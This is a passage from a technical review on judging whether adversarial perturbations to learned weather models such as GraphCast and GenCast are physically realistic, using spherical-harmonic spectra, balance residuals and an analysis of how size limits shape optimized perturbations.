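| 121–180 | 220–330 km | 55% | 1.5% | 38 |

Here the white perturbation has 89% of its variance above $l = 60$, while the reference has about 9%. Even if their total variances are equal, the ratio of their spectra changes by a factor of more than a thousand between the largest and smallest scales.

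The raw spectrum can be misleading even when it falls steeply. At fine scales the illustrative reference falls roughly as $l^{-3}$. A perturbation whose spectrum falls as $l^{-1}$ loses two thirds of its power between $l = 60$ and $l = 180$ and might look smooth on a graph, but its ratio to the reference rises ninefold over the same range.

Each variable needs its own reference spectrum. *Development of an offline and online hybrid model* (2024) trained networks to predict analysis increments, the changes that assimilation makes to the short forecast, and found that vorticity and divergence varied on smaller scales than the other variables. It also divided the spectrum of the networks' errors by the spectrum of the true increments, much as one would divide the spectrum of a perturbation, and the ratio tended to rise with wavenumber. The comparison stopped at $l = 15$, a wavelength of about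 2,700 km, so it cannot serve as a reference for the fine scales where adversarial noise is most likely.

### Splitting the wind

Wind needs different treatment because "eastward" has no meaning at the poles, and expanding each component as an ordinary field can create false fine-scale structure there. The solution is to compute the vorticity $\zeta$ (how fast the air spins locally) and the divergence $D$ (how fast it spreads out) and to expand those. The kinetic energy of the rotational and divergent parts is then

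$$E_{\text{rot}}(l) = \frac{a^2}{8\pi\, l(l+1)}\sum_m |\zeta_{lm}|^2, \qquad E_{\text{div}}(l) = \frac{a^2}{8\pi\, l(l+1)}\sum_m |D_{lm}|^2 ,$$

where $a$ is the Earth's radius. The divergent share is $E_{\text{div}}/(E_{\text{rot}}+E_{\text{div}})$.

Outside the tropics, large-scale wind is close to geostrophic balance and hardly converges or diverges, so its divergent share is small. Independent random changes to the two wind components have a divergent share of one half at every scale, as does a random change to the eastward wind alone if its pattern has no preferred direction. A share near one half at large scales therefore suggests that the optimization changed the two components without regard to how they are related in real weather.

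This test has already exposed noise in forecasts. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a summary of a study led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, reports that the two parts of GenCast's wind at 300 hPa have equal energy at wavelengths below about 400 km, as they would in random noise. The researchers suspect that some of the noise from which GenCast builds its forecasts remains in them.

If so, GenCast is a poor source of reference errors at fine scales. A spectrum of the one-step forecast errors that Imgrund and colleagues used to set their budget might contain too much fine-scale variance and make a noisy perturbation look normal. Differences between forecasts from deterministic learned models probably contain too little, because these models tend to smooth the fine scales. AICON's forecasts, for example, had less kinetic energy than the operational analysis at all three levels examined. Assimilation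 differences from a physics-based system avoid both problems.

A large divergent share may reflect a real correction rather than noise. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, averaged their 732 optimized changes to GraphCast's starting states and found a stronger Hadley circulation, the overturning of air between the tropics and subtropics. Much of that circulation is divergent wind, and they cite weather-balloon evidence that ERA5 underestimates its poleward flow at high altitude. The divergent share is therefore best compared with that of the reference errors, separately for the tropics and higher latitudes.

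### Errors that distort the spectrum

On a regular one-degree grid, the areas poleward of 60° contain a third of the points but cover only 13% of the Earth. An ordinary two-dimensional Fourier transform counts every cell equally, so it gives these areas about two and a half times their proper weight and makes features there look too broad from west to east. If a spectrum changes markedly after area weighting, it has this problem.

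Even a correct transform can miss some of the variance. If $\delta$ is independent noise of equal variance at every point of a one-degree grid, the harmonics up to $l = 180$ contain only about 62% of its area-weighted variance. The rest is at smaller scales and includes nearly all of the noise near the poles. The sum check described above detects this shortfall.

**Sharp-edged masks.** In one attack, Arif and colleagues set the perturbation to zero outside a rectangle over South America spanning 50° of longitude and 75° of latitude. A jump at an edge produces a spectrum that falls only as $l^{-2}$, however smooth the interior is. The ratio of this spectrum to a reference that falls as $l^{-3}$ keeps rising with wavenumber.

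The jump may have been large. Arif and colleagues report that the perturbation's overall size was 0.105 times that of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their formula includes noise in all 20 variables over the whole globe, but the attack changed only near-surface temperature inside the rectangle. At those points, a ratio of 0.105 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of almost 0.6 standard deviations. That is about 12 °C if one standard deviation is 21 °C, the global figure that Deng and colleagues give for ERA5.

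The $l^{-2}$ tail is a real and suspicious property of the perturbation if the attacker created the edge, because the network then receives the jump. If an analyst created the edge by cutting a region out of a global perturbation to study it, the tail is an artefact, and tapering the region at its edges will remove most of it.

**Averaging the perturbations.** The 732-case average from Vonich and Hakim is smooth and large-scale, but this is weak evidence that the individual perturbations are too. If each consists of a common pattern plus an independent part specific to its date, averaging $N$ cases divides the variance of the specific part by $N$. Here the reduction would be smaller than 732-fold, because perturbations for neighbouring dates were correlated. For height, temperature and wind, the correlation faded over 1 to 1.5 days, so much of each perturbation was specific to its date.

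The part specific to each perturbation also accounted for most of the error reduction. Adding only the average pattern to ERA5 reduced GraphCast's error by 1–2% over 30 days, far less than the individual changes did. The right procedure is to compute a spectrum for each perturbation and then average the spectra, because the spectrum of the average perturbation will have too little power at fine scales.

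**Scales finer than the model resolves.** A grid can represent finer scales than a model can use. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) tracked a one-degree GraphCast during training at $l = 100$, a wavelength of 400 km. The model learned to smooth temperature at this scale before it learned to predict it, and later regained only part of the lost amplitude. This is another reason power in $\delta$ near the grid's limit may have little influence on the forecast. When Vonich and Hakim added white noise to GraphCast's geopotential, the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed forecasts shrank before growing exponentially.

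Changing the grid can also distort this end of the spectrum. To test their one-degree perturbations in Pangu-Weather, Vonich and Hakim transferred them to a quarter-degree grid and set the added harmonics to zero. A spectrum of the result would drop abruptly near $l = 180$ because of the transfer, not because the perturbation is smooth. If one instead makes a one-degree reference by keeping every fourth point of a quarter-degree field, variance from waves too short for the coarser grid reappears at longer wavelengths, often as an upturn near the coarser grid's limit. Filtering out the short waves first prevents this.

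### What the cheaper measures can detect

Attack papers mostly use simpler measures of smoothness, some of which are sensitive to scale, though none of them replaces a spectrum.

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring points. One common form is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} |\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}| + |\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}| .$$

Total variation detects strong point-to-point noise, but it mixes scale with amplitude. A wave of 1 °C at a wavelength of 1,000 km has about the same total variation as one of 0.25 °C at 250 km. It also detects sharp edges poorly, because a sudden step of 1 °C along a line has the same total variation as a gradual rise of 1 °C.

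Arif and colleagues do not give their formula. Their penalty applies to the complete fields along the forecast, and only when a field's total variation exceeds its five-day average, so a rough perturbation is not penalized if the whole field stays below that threshold. In their example, the penalty made a visible patch more diffuse, but a less visible patch need not have the same spectrum as analysis errors.

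The formula for Moran's I, the spatial measure in *FABLE*, is

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}\;\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $w_{ij}$ the weight for each pair. Values near zero mean no spatial correlation. On a sphere with evenly spaced points and weights that depend only on distance, $I$ is a weighted average over the normalized spectrum, so many different spectra have the same value.

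Deng and colleagues weight each pair of points by inverse distance, which makes Moran's $I$ insensitive to fine structure. Close pairs have larger weights, but distant pairs are so much more numerous that, for evenly spaced points covering the globe, pairs less than 1,000 km apart contribute only about 8% of the total weight. In tests on ERA5 temperature, random noise changed $I$ by 0.044, while four iterative attacks changed it by only 0.0018 to 0.0023. The noise was also roughly 8 to 20 times larger than the attacks, so the gap may reflect size as much as spatial pattern. Computing $I$ for $\delta$ itself would remove the effect of size and at least detect a perturbation that is mostly white noise.

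Lagged autocorrelation can detect flicker between input states but gives no information about horizontal scale. It also needs a reasonably long series. The models that Deng and colleagues attacked took 12 time steps, whereas GraphCast and GenCast take two. With two values $x_1$ and $x_2$, the deviations from the mean are equal and opposite, and the lag-one autocorrelation is

$$\frac{(x_1-\bar{x})(x_2-\bar{x})}{(x_1-\bar{x})^2+(x_2-\bar{x})^2} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

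whenever the values differ. No perturbation can change this result unless it makes them equal, so for these models the measure is useless. The spectrum of the difference between the two parts of $\delta$ is a better test.

Wavelet bands come closest to a spectrum. A wavelet transform separates a field into components of different scales but, unlike spherical harmonics, also records where each component is, so it can find a patch of noise over one region that a global spectrum would dilute. However, its bands are defined in multiples of the grid spacing, not in fixed distances. One level of the simple transform in *FABLE* separates waves of roughly two to four grid spacings from everything longer. From north to south, that range is about 220 to 440 km on the study's one-degree North American grid and about 1,250 to 2,500 km on its 5.6-degree ERA5 grid. The latter is the size of ordinary weather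 systems, so "high-frequency" perturbations in the ERA5 experiments are not fine-scale noise in the meteorological sense. Wavelet bands must be converted to kilometres before they can be compared with reference errors, and the west–east distances shrink towards the poles.

### The missing published spectra

No one appears to have published a spherical-harmonic spectrum of an adversarial perturbation to a global learned weather model. The claims of realism by Imgrund and colleagues, Arif and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues therefore lack the most direct test of scale. All three groups have released their code, so other researchers could run that test.

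The closest published result is the spectrum of a forecast rather than of a perturbation. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) optimized the starting state of NeuralGCM, a hybrid of a physics-based model and a neural network, to intensify the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. The optimized simulation had more power than the original at wavenumbers 2 to 4, especially at 3. The perturbation to the starting state could have had a very different spectrum.

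The evidence is mixed for optimized starting states in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim report that their changes to these states, though partly noisy at small scales, were on average comparable in size to typical analysis error for all variables. But their map of the standard deviation of the temperature changes shows a faint web along GraphCast's internal mesh. A spectrum could easily hide this pattern because it adds up variance regardless of position, so a map of the perturbation is worth checking too.

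## Checking geostrophic, thermal-wind and hydrostatic balance

A spectrum describes one variable at a time, so a perturbation can have realistic variance at every scale in wind, temperature and geopotential and still combine them in a way that never occurs, such as a new low with no wind around it. Such combinations are easy to produce because learned models take these variables as separate inputs. In one-degree GraphCast, hydrostatic balance should relate geopotential to temperature at every grid point in each of the twelve layers between pressure levels, which gives about 780,000 relations among the model's five million input values. An ordinary attack does not enforce these relations.

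### The relations as residuals

Take a lower pressure level $p_1$ and an upper level $p_2$. For a perturbation with changes $\delta\mathbf{v}$ in horizontal wind, $\delta\Phi$ in geopotential and $\delta T_v$ in virtual temperature (temperature corrected for humidity), the residuals of geostrophic, hydrostatic and thermal-wind balance are

$$r_g = \delta\mathbf{v} - \frac{1}{f}\,\hat{k}\times\nabla\delta\Phi ,$$

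$$r_h = \delta\Phi_2 - \delta\Phi_1 - R\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)\delta\overline{T}_v ,$$

$$r_t = \delta\mathbf{v}_2 - \delta\mathbf{v}_1 - \frac{R}{f}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)\hat{k}\times\nabla\,\delta\overline{T}_v .$$

Here $f$ is the Coriolis parameter, $R$ = 287 J/(kg K) is the gas constant for dry air, and $\hat{k}\times$ turns a horizontal vector 90° anticlockwise. The bar denotes the mean over the layer. *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues, 2025) approximates this mean by averaging the values at the two levels.

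The geostrophic residual is zero if the wind change is parallel to the contours of the height change and has the right speed. The hydrostatic residual is zero if warmer layers are thicker by the right amount. Thermal-wind balance relates the change of wind with height to horizontal temperature contrasts.

All three relations are linear in wind, geopotential and virtual temperature, so one can apply the formulas directly to the perturbation $\delta$. The resulting residual is exactly the residual of the attacked state minus that of the original analysis.

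Humidity complicates this slightly. Virtual temperature is $T_v = T(1+0.6078\,q)$, where $q$ is the specific humidity in kilograms of vapour per kilogram of air. The formula multiplies temperature by humidity, so one has to compute $T_v$ for both states and then subtract. Skipping this step can produce a false result, because adding one gram of vapour per kilogram to air at 280 K raises $T_v$ by 0.17 K even if the temperature stays the same.

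The thermal-wind residual contains no independent information if the other two are available, since

$$r_t = r_{g,2} - r_{g,1} + \frac{1}{f}\,\hat{k}\times\nabla r_h .$$

The thermal-wind residual is still useful when an attack leaves geopotential unchanged. Ueyama and colleagues changed only wind and temperature, so their perturbations are bound to violate geostrophic and hydrostatic balance. The residual would show whether the wind and temperature changes are at least consistent with each other.

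To compare perturbations of different sizes, one can divide the geostrophic residual by the size of the changes:

$$I_g = \frac{\langle|\delta\mathbf{v}-\delta\mathbf{v}_g|^2\rangle}{\langle|\delta\mathbf{v}|^2\rangle+\langle|\delta\mathbf{v}_g|^2\rangle} ,$$

where $\delta\mathbf{v}_g$ is the geostrophic wind for $\delta\Phi$ and the angle brackets are area-weighted averages. This index is 0 for perfect balance and 1 if the wind and height changes are unrelated or one of them is missing. It reaches 2 if the wind blows at the right speed in the wrong direction, as around a low that spins like a high.

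### Two worked examples

Suppose an attack warms the whole layer between 850 and 500 hPa by 1 K and changes nothing else. The layer should become thicker by

$$\frac{R}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{850}{500}\right)\times 1\ \text{K} \approx 15.5\ \text{m}.$$

The perturbation contains no change in thickness, so the residual is the full 15.5 metres (152 m²/s² in geopotential). An attack on one variable always leaves such a residual. The near-surface temperature attack by Arif and colleagues is an extreme case, because nothing changes correspondingly at the pressure levels above the surface.

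For the second example, take a height wave of amplitude $A$ and wavelength $\lambda$, with its crests running north–south. The matching wind has amplitude

$$v = \frac{2\pi g A}{f\lambda} .$$

At 45° latitude, geostrophic balance requires a height wave with an amplitude of 10 metres to have a wind of about 1.2 metres per second if its wavelength is 5,000 km, and about 12 metres per second if it is 500 km. A height change without the matching wind therefore violates the balance much more at fine scales.

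When a perturbation changes the wind but not the height, the missing height change grows with wavelength. A wind wave of 1 metre per second should come with a height wave of 8.4 metres at 5,000 km but only 0.84 metres at 500 km. An analysis could easily be wrong by 0.84 metres in height, whereas an error of 12 metres per second in wind would be remarkable. The same imbalance can look trivial or enormous depending on whether it is expressed as height or wind, so it is best to compare the missing change with the usual analysis error in that variable.

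### What the atmosphere does with an unbalanced change

Gravity waves disperse an unbalanced change as part of a process called geostrophic adjustment. Air accelerates from high pressure towards low pressure, the Coriolis force turns it, and the part of the change that the waves do not carry away settles into balance.

Whether the wind or the height field survives depends on the Rossby radius, $L_R = c/f$, the distance that a gravity wave of speed $c$ travels in the time $1/f$ (about 2.7 hours at 45°). In the simplest theory, which has a single wave, constant $f$ and no background wind, a height change without wind keeps the fraction

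$$\frac{1}{1+(2\pi L_R/\lambda)^2}$$

of its amplitude. A change to the rotational wind without any height change keeps one minus this fraction. The wave speed depends on how deep the disturbance is. The Rossby radius in middle latitudes is about 1,000 km for a disturbance as deep as the troposphere and about 100 km for one that is only a kilometre or so deep.

| Wavelength | Height change kept, Rossby radius 1,000 km | Height change kept, Rossby radius 100 km |
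|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 39% | 98% |
| 1,000 km | 2.5% | 72% |
| 500 km | 0.6% | 39% |

A deep 1,000-km ripple in the height field would therefore mostly disperse, but a shallow one would keep most of its height and develop a matching wind. For deep disturbances at fine scales, the atmosphere quickly removes a change in height but keeps a change in wind. If a learned forecast depends strongly on a deep 500-km height pattern without wind, the network is responding to something that the atmosphere would largely erase.

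Most geostrophic adjustment takes place within several hours to a day. The natural period of the Coriolis turning is 17 hours at 45° latitude and much longer near the equator. Sound waves remove hydrostatic imbalance within minutes, and many physics-based models cannot represent it. ECMWF's model is hydrostatic, as Subramaniam and colleagues note. Hydrostatic models calculate geopotential from temperature, humidity and surface pressure, so they would discard a change to geopotential alone.

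Learned models respond to such a change. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) lowered the 500-hPa height by 100 metres at a point over the western North Pacific, tapering the change to zero 2,000 km away. They left all other variables and levels at their winter averages and ran versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of 1, 3 and 6 hours.

After one hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. By three hours the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and by six hours it was blowing nearly parallel to the height contours. The low had weakened from 100 to 58 metres. When Hakim and Masanam put the disturbance on the equator, the wind turned more slowly, and signals travelled along the equator at about 20 metres per second, which is typical of tropical gravity waves.

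This agreement with theory is good evidence that Pangu-Weather has learned something about geostrophic adjustment, since its training data contain hardly any states so far out of balance. But the agreement is qualitative, because the study did not run the same experiment in a physics-based model. A 100-metre change is also far larger than ordinary analysis errors, and networks can respond differently to very small changes.

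The experiment suggests that an attacker can still change a forecast with unbalanced inputs. After six hours, more than half of the height change remained, and a matching wind had developed. The same input would have had no effect in a hydrostatic model.

### Why the analysis sets the baseline

No analysis is perfectly balanced. Jet streaks, fronts and storms contain real ageostrophic wind, the part of the wind that geostrophic balance does not explain. Assimilation also introduces small imbalances. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* that assimilation brings the state closer to observations, which can move it slightly away from the governing equations. Storing the result on pressure levels adds interpolation errors. In ERA5 with all 37 levels, Subramaniam and colleagues found typical hydrostatic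 residuals of around 0.2 K in the lower atmosphere.

Anyone who compares the attacked state with perfect balance will therefore blame the attack for imbalances that were already there. The remedy is to subtract the residual of the unperturbed analysis at every point, which gives the residual of $\delta$. Subtracting only the global averages is much less sensitive. If the two residual fields are uncorrelated, their mean squares add. Suppose the analysis has a root-mean-square geostrophic residual of 5 metres per second and the perturbation adds one of 1 metre per second. The total is then

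$$\sqrt{5^2+1^2} \approx 5.1$$

metres per second, so the average rises by only 0.1 although the perturbation may be completely unbalanced.

A researcher who has both the original and altered states can avoid this problem, but a forecasting centre under attack has only the altered one. If background error is 1 K, the larger reading of the GenCast attack's budget allows temperature changes of about 0.07 K, well below the 0.2 K residual that is normal in ERA5. A simple threshold on the hydrostatic residual would therefore probably miss the attack. A defender would have to know the usual pattern of the residuals as well as their size.

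Analysis errors also contain imbalance, so a realistic perturbation can have nonzero residuals even after subtraction. Its residuals should be compared with those of differences between members of an assimilation ensemble at the same level and latitude. Forecasts from learned models are a poor substitute for the ensemble because they can develop imbalances themselves, as *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) found for Pangu-Weather.

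### How recent work scores balance

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct published scheme for checking balance, an open-source toolkit that evaluates learned forecasts with nine measures of conservation, spectra and balance. For geostrophic balance, the toolkit computes the root-mean-square difference between the forecast wind and the geostrophic wind, excluding latitudes within 10° of the equator and the points at the poles. For hydrostatic balance, it compares the thickness of the 850–500 hPa layer with the thickness implied by the layer's virtual temperature. It then subtracts the ERA5 value from each result to give an excess imbalance. The target is zero excess, so a forecast can also score badly by being more balanced than ERA5.

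Kasteleyn and colleagues applied this to ten-day forecasts starting on every day of 2020. HRES is ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, and FuXi is another learned model.

| Model | Excess geostrophic imbalance, 12 h (m/s) | Same, 240 h | Excess hydrostatic imbalance, 12 h (m²/s²) | Same, 240 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.29 | 0.17 | −0.74 | −1.67 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.95 | 1.76 | −4.33 | −12.26 |
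| GraphCast | −0.25 | 2.08 | −3.98 | −19.45 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.32 | −0.50 | −3.63 | −11.92 |
| FuXi | 4.90 | 28.79 | −10.08 | −33.63 |

Most of the models stayed fairly close to ERA5 in geostrophic balance, but FuXi's wind and pressure fields became inconsistent with each other. The hydrostatic excess was negative for every model, meaning that the forecasts were closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing and do not count it as an improvement. The amounts are physically small, with GraphCast's excess of −19.45 m²/s² corresponding to about 2 metres of thickness or 0.13 K.

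Replacing ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference did not change the trends, but it shifted the hydrostatic scores by up to 1.3 m²/s². Using ordinary instead of virtual temperature changed them by up to about 4 m²/s². These shifts hardly matter for ranking forecasts, but they matter more for small perturbations, because a 0.07 K change throughout the layer corresponds to only about 11 m²/s². Studies of small perturbations should therefore use one reference throughout and include humidity.

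Forecast accuracy is a poor predictor of these scores. In Pangu-Weather's daily forecasts, the error in 500-hPa geopotential accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the geostrophic residual.

The other scheme is the Physical Consistency Score in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, which combines four tests. The geostrophic test uses the ratio

$$\sqrt{\frac{\langle|\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}_g|^2\rangle}{\langle|\mathbf{v}|^2\rangle}} ,$$

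averaged over middle latitudes. A second test divides the mean square divergence of the wind by its mean square vorticity. The remaining two compare the wind shear between 500 and 850 hPa with the thermal wind, and the thickness of layers with their temperature. Each ratio $R_i$ becomes a sub-score

$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{R_i}{R_{i,\max}}\right),$$

where $R_{i,\max}$ represents severe imbalance. The overall score is the average of the four sub-scores. The paper describes the four constraints as independent, but thermal-wind balance follows from the geostrophic and hydrostatic relations, so the average partly counts the same imbalance twice.

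ERA5 scores only about 0.55, and the paper concludes that a model with a much higher score would be too constrained. Among the ten learned models tested, Pangu-Weather stayed at about 0.63 through day 15, while FuXi fell from 0.61 on day 1 to 0.34. The hydrostatic sub-score was about 0.9 for every model, so it barely distinguished them.

Two of the results are relevant to adversarial noise. AIFS-ENS, a learned ensemble model from ECMWF, scored only about 0.11 on the divergence test. The suggested cause is that the random noise used inside the network to make ensemble members differ also creates incoherent convergence and divergence. Atlas, a diffusion model from NVIDIA, kept a realistic amount of energy at fine scales, yet its overall balance score fell to about 0.40 by day 15, so a forecast with a good spectrum still needs a balance check.

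Both schemes need modification before they can assess a perturbation. When they are applied to the whole attacked state, the analysis's own imbalance dilutes the perturbation's. When they are applied to $\delta$ alone, the geostrophic ratio in the Physical Consistency Score becomes infinite for an attack that changes only height, because the ratio divides by the wind change. The index $I_g$ avoids this problem because its denominator includes both the height and wind changes.

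### Where the checks mislead

Geostrophic balance fails near the equator because the Coriolis parameter $f$ approaches zero. For the same height wave, the geostrophic wind is eight times as strong at 5° latitude as at 45°, and the real wind does not match it. A global average of geostrophic imbalance that includes the tropics can therefore be almost meaningless. Hydrostatic balance still holds in the tropics, so it is the better test there.

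The geostrophic relation is most reliable in the middle troposphere outside the tropics. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) shows that ERA5's 500-hPa wind in the northern midlatitudes closely matches the geostrophic wind.

Near the ground, friction slows the wind and turns it towards low pressure, so an error in the analysis there can be realistic without being geostrophic. Over high ground, some pressure levels lie below the surface, where the data are extrapolated. It makes sense to exclude these points and to rely mainly on levels above the boundary layer (the lowest kilometre or so, where friction matters).

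**Tropical cyclones.** Air moving in a tight circle also needs a force to keep it turning, which geostrophic balance leaves out. Gradient-wind balance includes it:

$$\frac{u^2}{r} + f u = \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial r} ,$$

where $u$ is the wind around the centre and $r$ the distance from it. At 20° latitude and 200 km from the centre, a balanced wind of 25 metres per second requires a pressure gradient that the geostrophic formula would translate into 88 metres per second. At 50 km, a wind of 50 metres per second would become more than 1,000.

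This relation is not linear, so one cannot apply it to $\delta$ alone. For a small change to an existing storm, it becomes

$$\left(f + \frac{2u}{r}\right)\delta u \approx \frac{\partial\,\delta\Phi}{\partial r} .$$

At the 200-km point, the factor in brackets is about six times $f$. A realistic perturbation to the storm therefore changes the wind by only a sixth as much as geostrophic balance predicts. An analyst who used the geostrophic formula would wrongly reject this perturbation. The exception matters because hurricanes are obvious targets for attack.

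Pasquini and colleagues used both relations to study Poly, a severe storm outside the tropics that hit the Netherlands in July 2023. They compared forecasts from Bris, a learned model with a 2.5-km grid over northern Europe, with a physics-based model and with analyses. For the geostrophic test they kept only points with a low Rossby number,

$$Ro = \frac{|(\mathbf{v}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{v}|}{f|\mathbf{v}|} < 0.1 ,$$

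which selects places where the Coriolis force is much larger than the force needed to bend or accelerate the flow. An analyst could use the same mask on a perturbation, calculating $Ro$ from the unperturbed analysis.

Near the storm's centre, the analysis and the physics-based forecast departed from gradient-wind balance by up to about 15 metres per second, while the Bris forecast mostly stayed within 5. Although Bris was closest to balance, its forecast was the least realistic in strength because its winds were too weak.

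The geostrophic wind is calculated from a derivative of the height field, which magnifies fine scales. At 45°, a height ripple of 0.1 metres with a wavelength of 10 km implies a wind of about 6 metres per second. Bris's raw 500-hPa forecasts had unrealistically large departures from geostrophic balance, but averaging the fields over blocks of 7 or 13 grid points brought the departures close to those in the analyses. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) found the same kind of noise in several global models' forecasts of Storm Ciarán, and smoothing removed it. In *FastNet* (2025), the geostrophic wind from a learned model showed honeycomb patterns.

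A large geostrophic residual can therefore come from either a serious mismatch in weather systems or a tiny amount of noise in geopotential. Filtering $\delta$ into scale bands and computing the residual for each band distinguishes the two cases. A large residual is strong evidence of implausibility only at the larger scales.

Convection cannot explain a large hydrostatic residual in a perturbation to a quarter-degree global model such as GraphCast. Strong updraughts in thunderstorms violate hydrostatic balance, but Subramaniam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that circulations wider than about 20 km are very nearly hydrostatic. The model's grid spacing is already larger than that.

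**Widely spaced levels.** Averaging the temperature at the top and bottom of a layer works well only if the layer is thin or temperature varies smoothly through it. Subramaniam and colleagues found much larger residuals in ERA5 when they used only six levels above 1000 hPa than when they used the full set. Their published thresholds imply a median residual of about 0.3 K between 850 and 700 hPa, but about 2.4 K between 250 and 100 hPa. These residuals come from the calculation, not from real imbalances.

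Much of this error cancels when one tests $\delta$, because the original and altered states share it. However, the test does not detect a temperature perturbation that alternates in sign from one level to the next. If an attack warms the 850-hPa level by 1 K, cools the next level by 1 K, warms the one above, and so on, the average change in every layer is zero, so the hydrostatic residual is zero without any change in height. Such a vertical zigzag is very unlikely to be an analysis error. A plot of $\delta T_v$ against height reveals it.

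The same weakness affects attempts to create balanced fields. Subramaniam and colleagues first tried to make their network calculate virtual temperature from height, one level at a time from the bottom up. This failed, partly because errors accumulated from level to level.

### Unbalanced errors and balanced fictions

Real forecast errors can be unbalanced. According to *Modal view of the flow dependency of forecast errors*, about half of the global forecast-error variance in an ECMWF assimilation ensemble was unbalanced. The unbalanced part grew most in large-scale waves along the equator, while balanced errors dominated the growth in middle latitudes. A perturbation with a moderate residual may therefore be ordinary, especially in the tropics. One with no residual could even be suspicious, since natural errors are rarely fully balanced.

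Balance also does not limit a perturbation's size. Multiplying a balanced perturbation by 100 leaves $I_g$ unchanged because the balance relation is linear. A balanced perturbation may also be in the wrong place or at the wrong scales.

The clearest evidence comes from physics-based models. In *The Characteristics of Key Analysis Errors*, Caron, Yau and colleagues (2007) studied a Canadian Meteorological Centre algorithm that used an adjoint model to find the changes to the starting state that most reduced 24-hour forecast error. The changes were strongly out of balance for all four analyses they examined. An experiment with known errors suggested that the algorithm itself caused the imbalance, because it always chose unbalanced changes that corrected the mass field (pressure and temperature) more than the wind, whatever the true errors were.

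They then isolated the balanced part of the changes using potential vorticity, which combines the spin of the air with its stratification and can be used to reconstruct balanced wind and temperature fields. This part contained the essential information for improving the forecast. The unbalanced remainder did not grow and contributed nothing to the improvement.

Removing the imbalance also brought the corrected analyses slightly closer to the observations, but the original analyses were still closer. Caron and colleagues concluded that even the balanced changes could not justifiably count as analysis errors, although they improved the forecast.

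Separating an adversarial perturbation in a similar way would show whether its effect depends on imbalance. If the balanced part alone produces nearly the same false forecast in the learned model, the imbalance was incidental, and a balance check would not stop the attack. If the false forecast disappears, the network was responding to the unbalanced part, which had no effect in the Canadian model.

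## How the loss and the size limit shape a perturbation

An attack's method can itself create imbalance, as the Canadian algorithm did. An optimizer combines the model's gradient with a loss and a size limit, and the limit alone can make the perturbation noisy or smooth, balanced or unbalanced. It helps to work out what the limit would produce by itself before attributing a strange-looking perturbation to the network.

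### The best small change under each limit

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the forecast quantity $J$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta J \approx g\cdot\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $J$ with respect to the $n$ values of the starting state. The formulas below make this sum as large as possible. An attacker who wants to lower $J$ reverses the sign of $\delta$.

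Suppose first that the root-mean-square size of $\delta$ may not exceed $\varepsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\;\frac{g}{|g|} .$$

The perturbation is then a scaled copy of the gradient map, so it has the same spectrum. The attack on GenCast uses this type of limit, applied to each variable separately.

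If the limit instead caps the largest change at any point, as in *FABLE*, each term of the sum can be maximized separately, and the answer is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) .$$

Every value with a nonzero gradient changes by the full $\varepsilon$, and the strength of the gradient no longer matters.

The remaining case is a limit on the covariance-weighted distance, $\delta^{\top}C^{-1}\delta \le \varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the reference errors. Writing $\delta = C^{1/2}u$ turns the limit into $|u|\le\varepsilon$ and the effect into $(C^{1/2}g)\cdot u$. The best $u$ is therefore proportional to $C^{1/2}g$, which gives

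$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{C g}{\sqrt{g^{\top} C g}} .$$

Each column of $C$ describes the errors that typically accompany an error in one input value. Multiplying $C$ by $g$ adds up these columns, weighted by how much the forecast depends on each value. If $J$ depends only on the temperature at one point, the first two limits change only that temperature. The covariance limit also changes the temperature nearby and, if $C$ links the variables, the geopotential and wind. If every column satisfies a linear balance relation, so does their weighted sum.

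Leutbecher and Palmer's (2008) review of ensemble forecasting gives the statistical reason for preferring this limit. If errors are Gaussian with covariance $C$, all perturbations at the same covariance-weighted distance are equally likely, so the optimizer finds the most effective of them. Under the other limits, it can achieve a larger effect with an unlikely perturbation.

The two neighbouring points from the earlier example, whose errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, show how different the answers can be. Let the gradient be 1 at the first point and −0.2 at the second. Each perturbation in the table is scaled to change the first point by 1.

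| Limit | Best perturbation | Effect on $J$ | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square | (1, −0.2) | 1.04 | 7.4 |
| Largest value | (1, −1) | 1.20 | 20 |
| Covariance | (1, 0.85) | 0.83 | 1.0 |

Under the covariance limit, the change at the second point has the opposite sign. Raising the second value slightly weakens the attack, but a change at the first point alone would be so unusual that the attacker does better by changing both. The same model and gradient therefore produce a perturbation that alternates in sign between neighbours under one limit and an almost uniform perturbation under the other.

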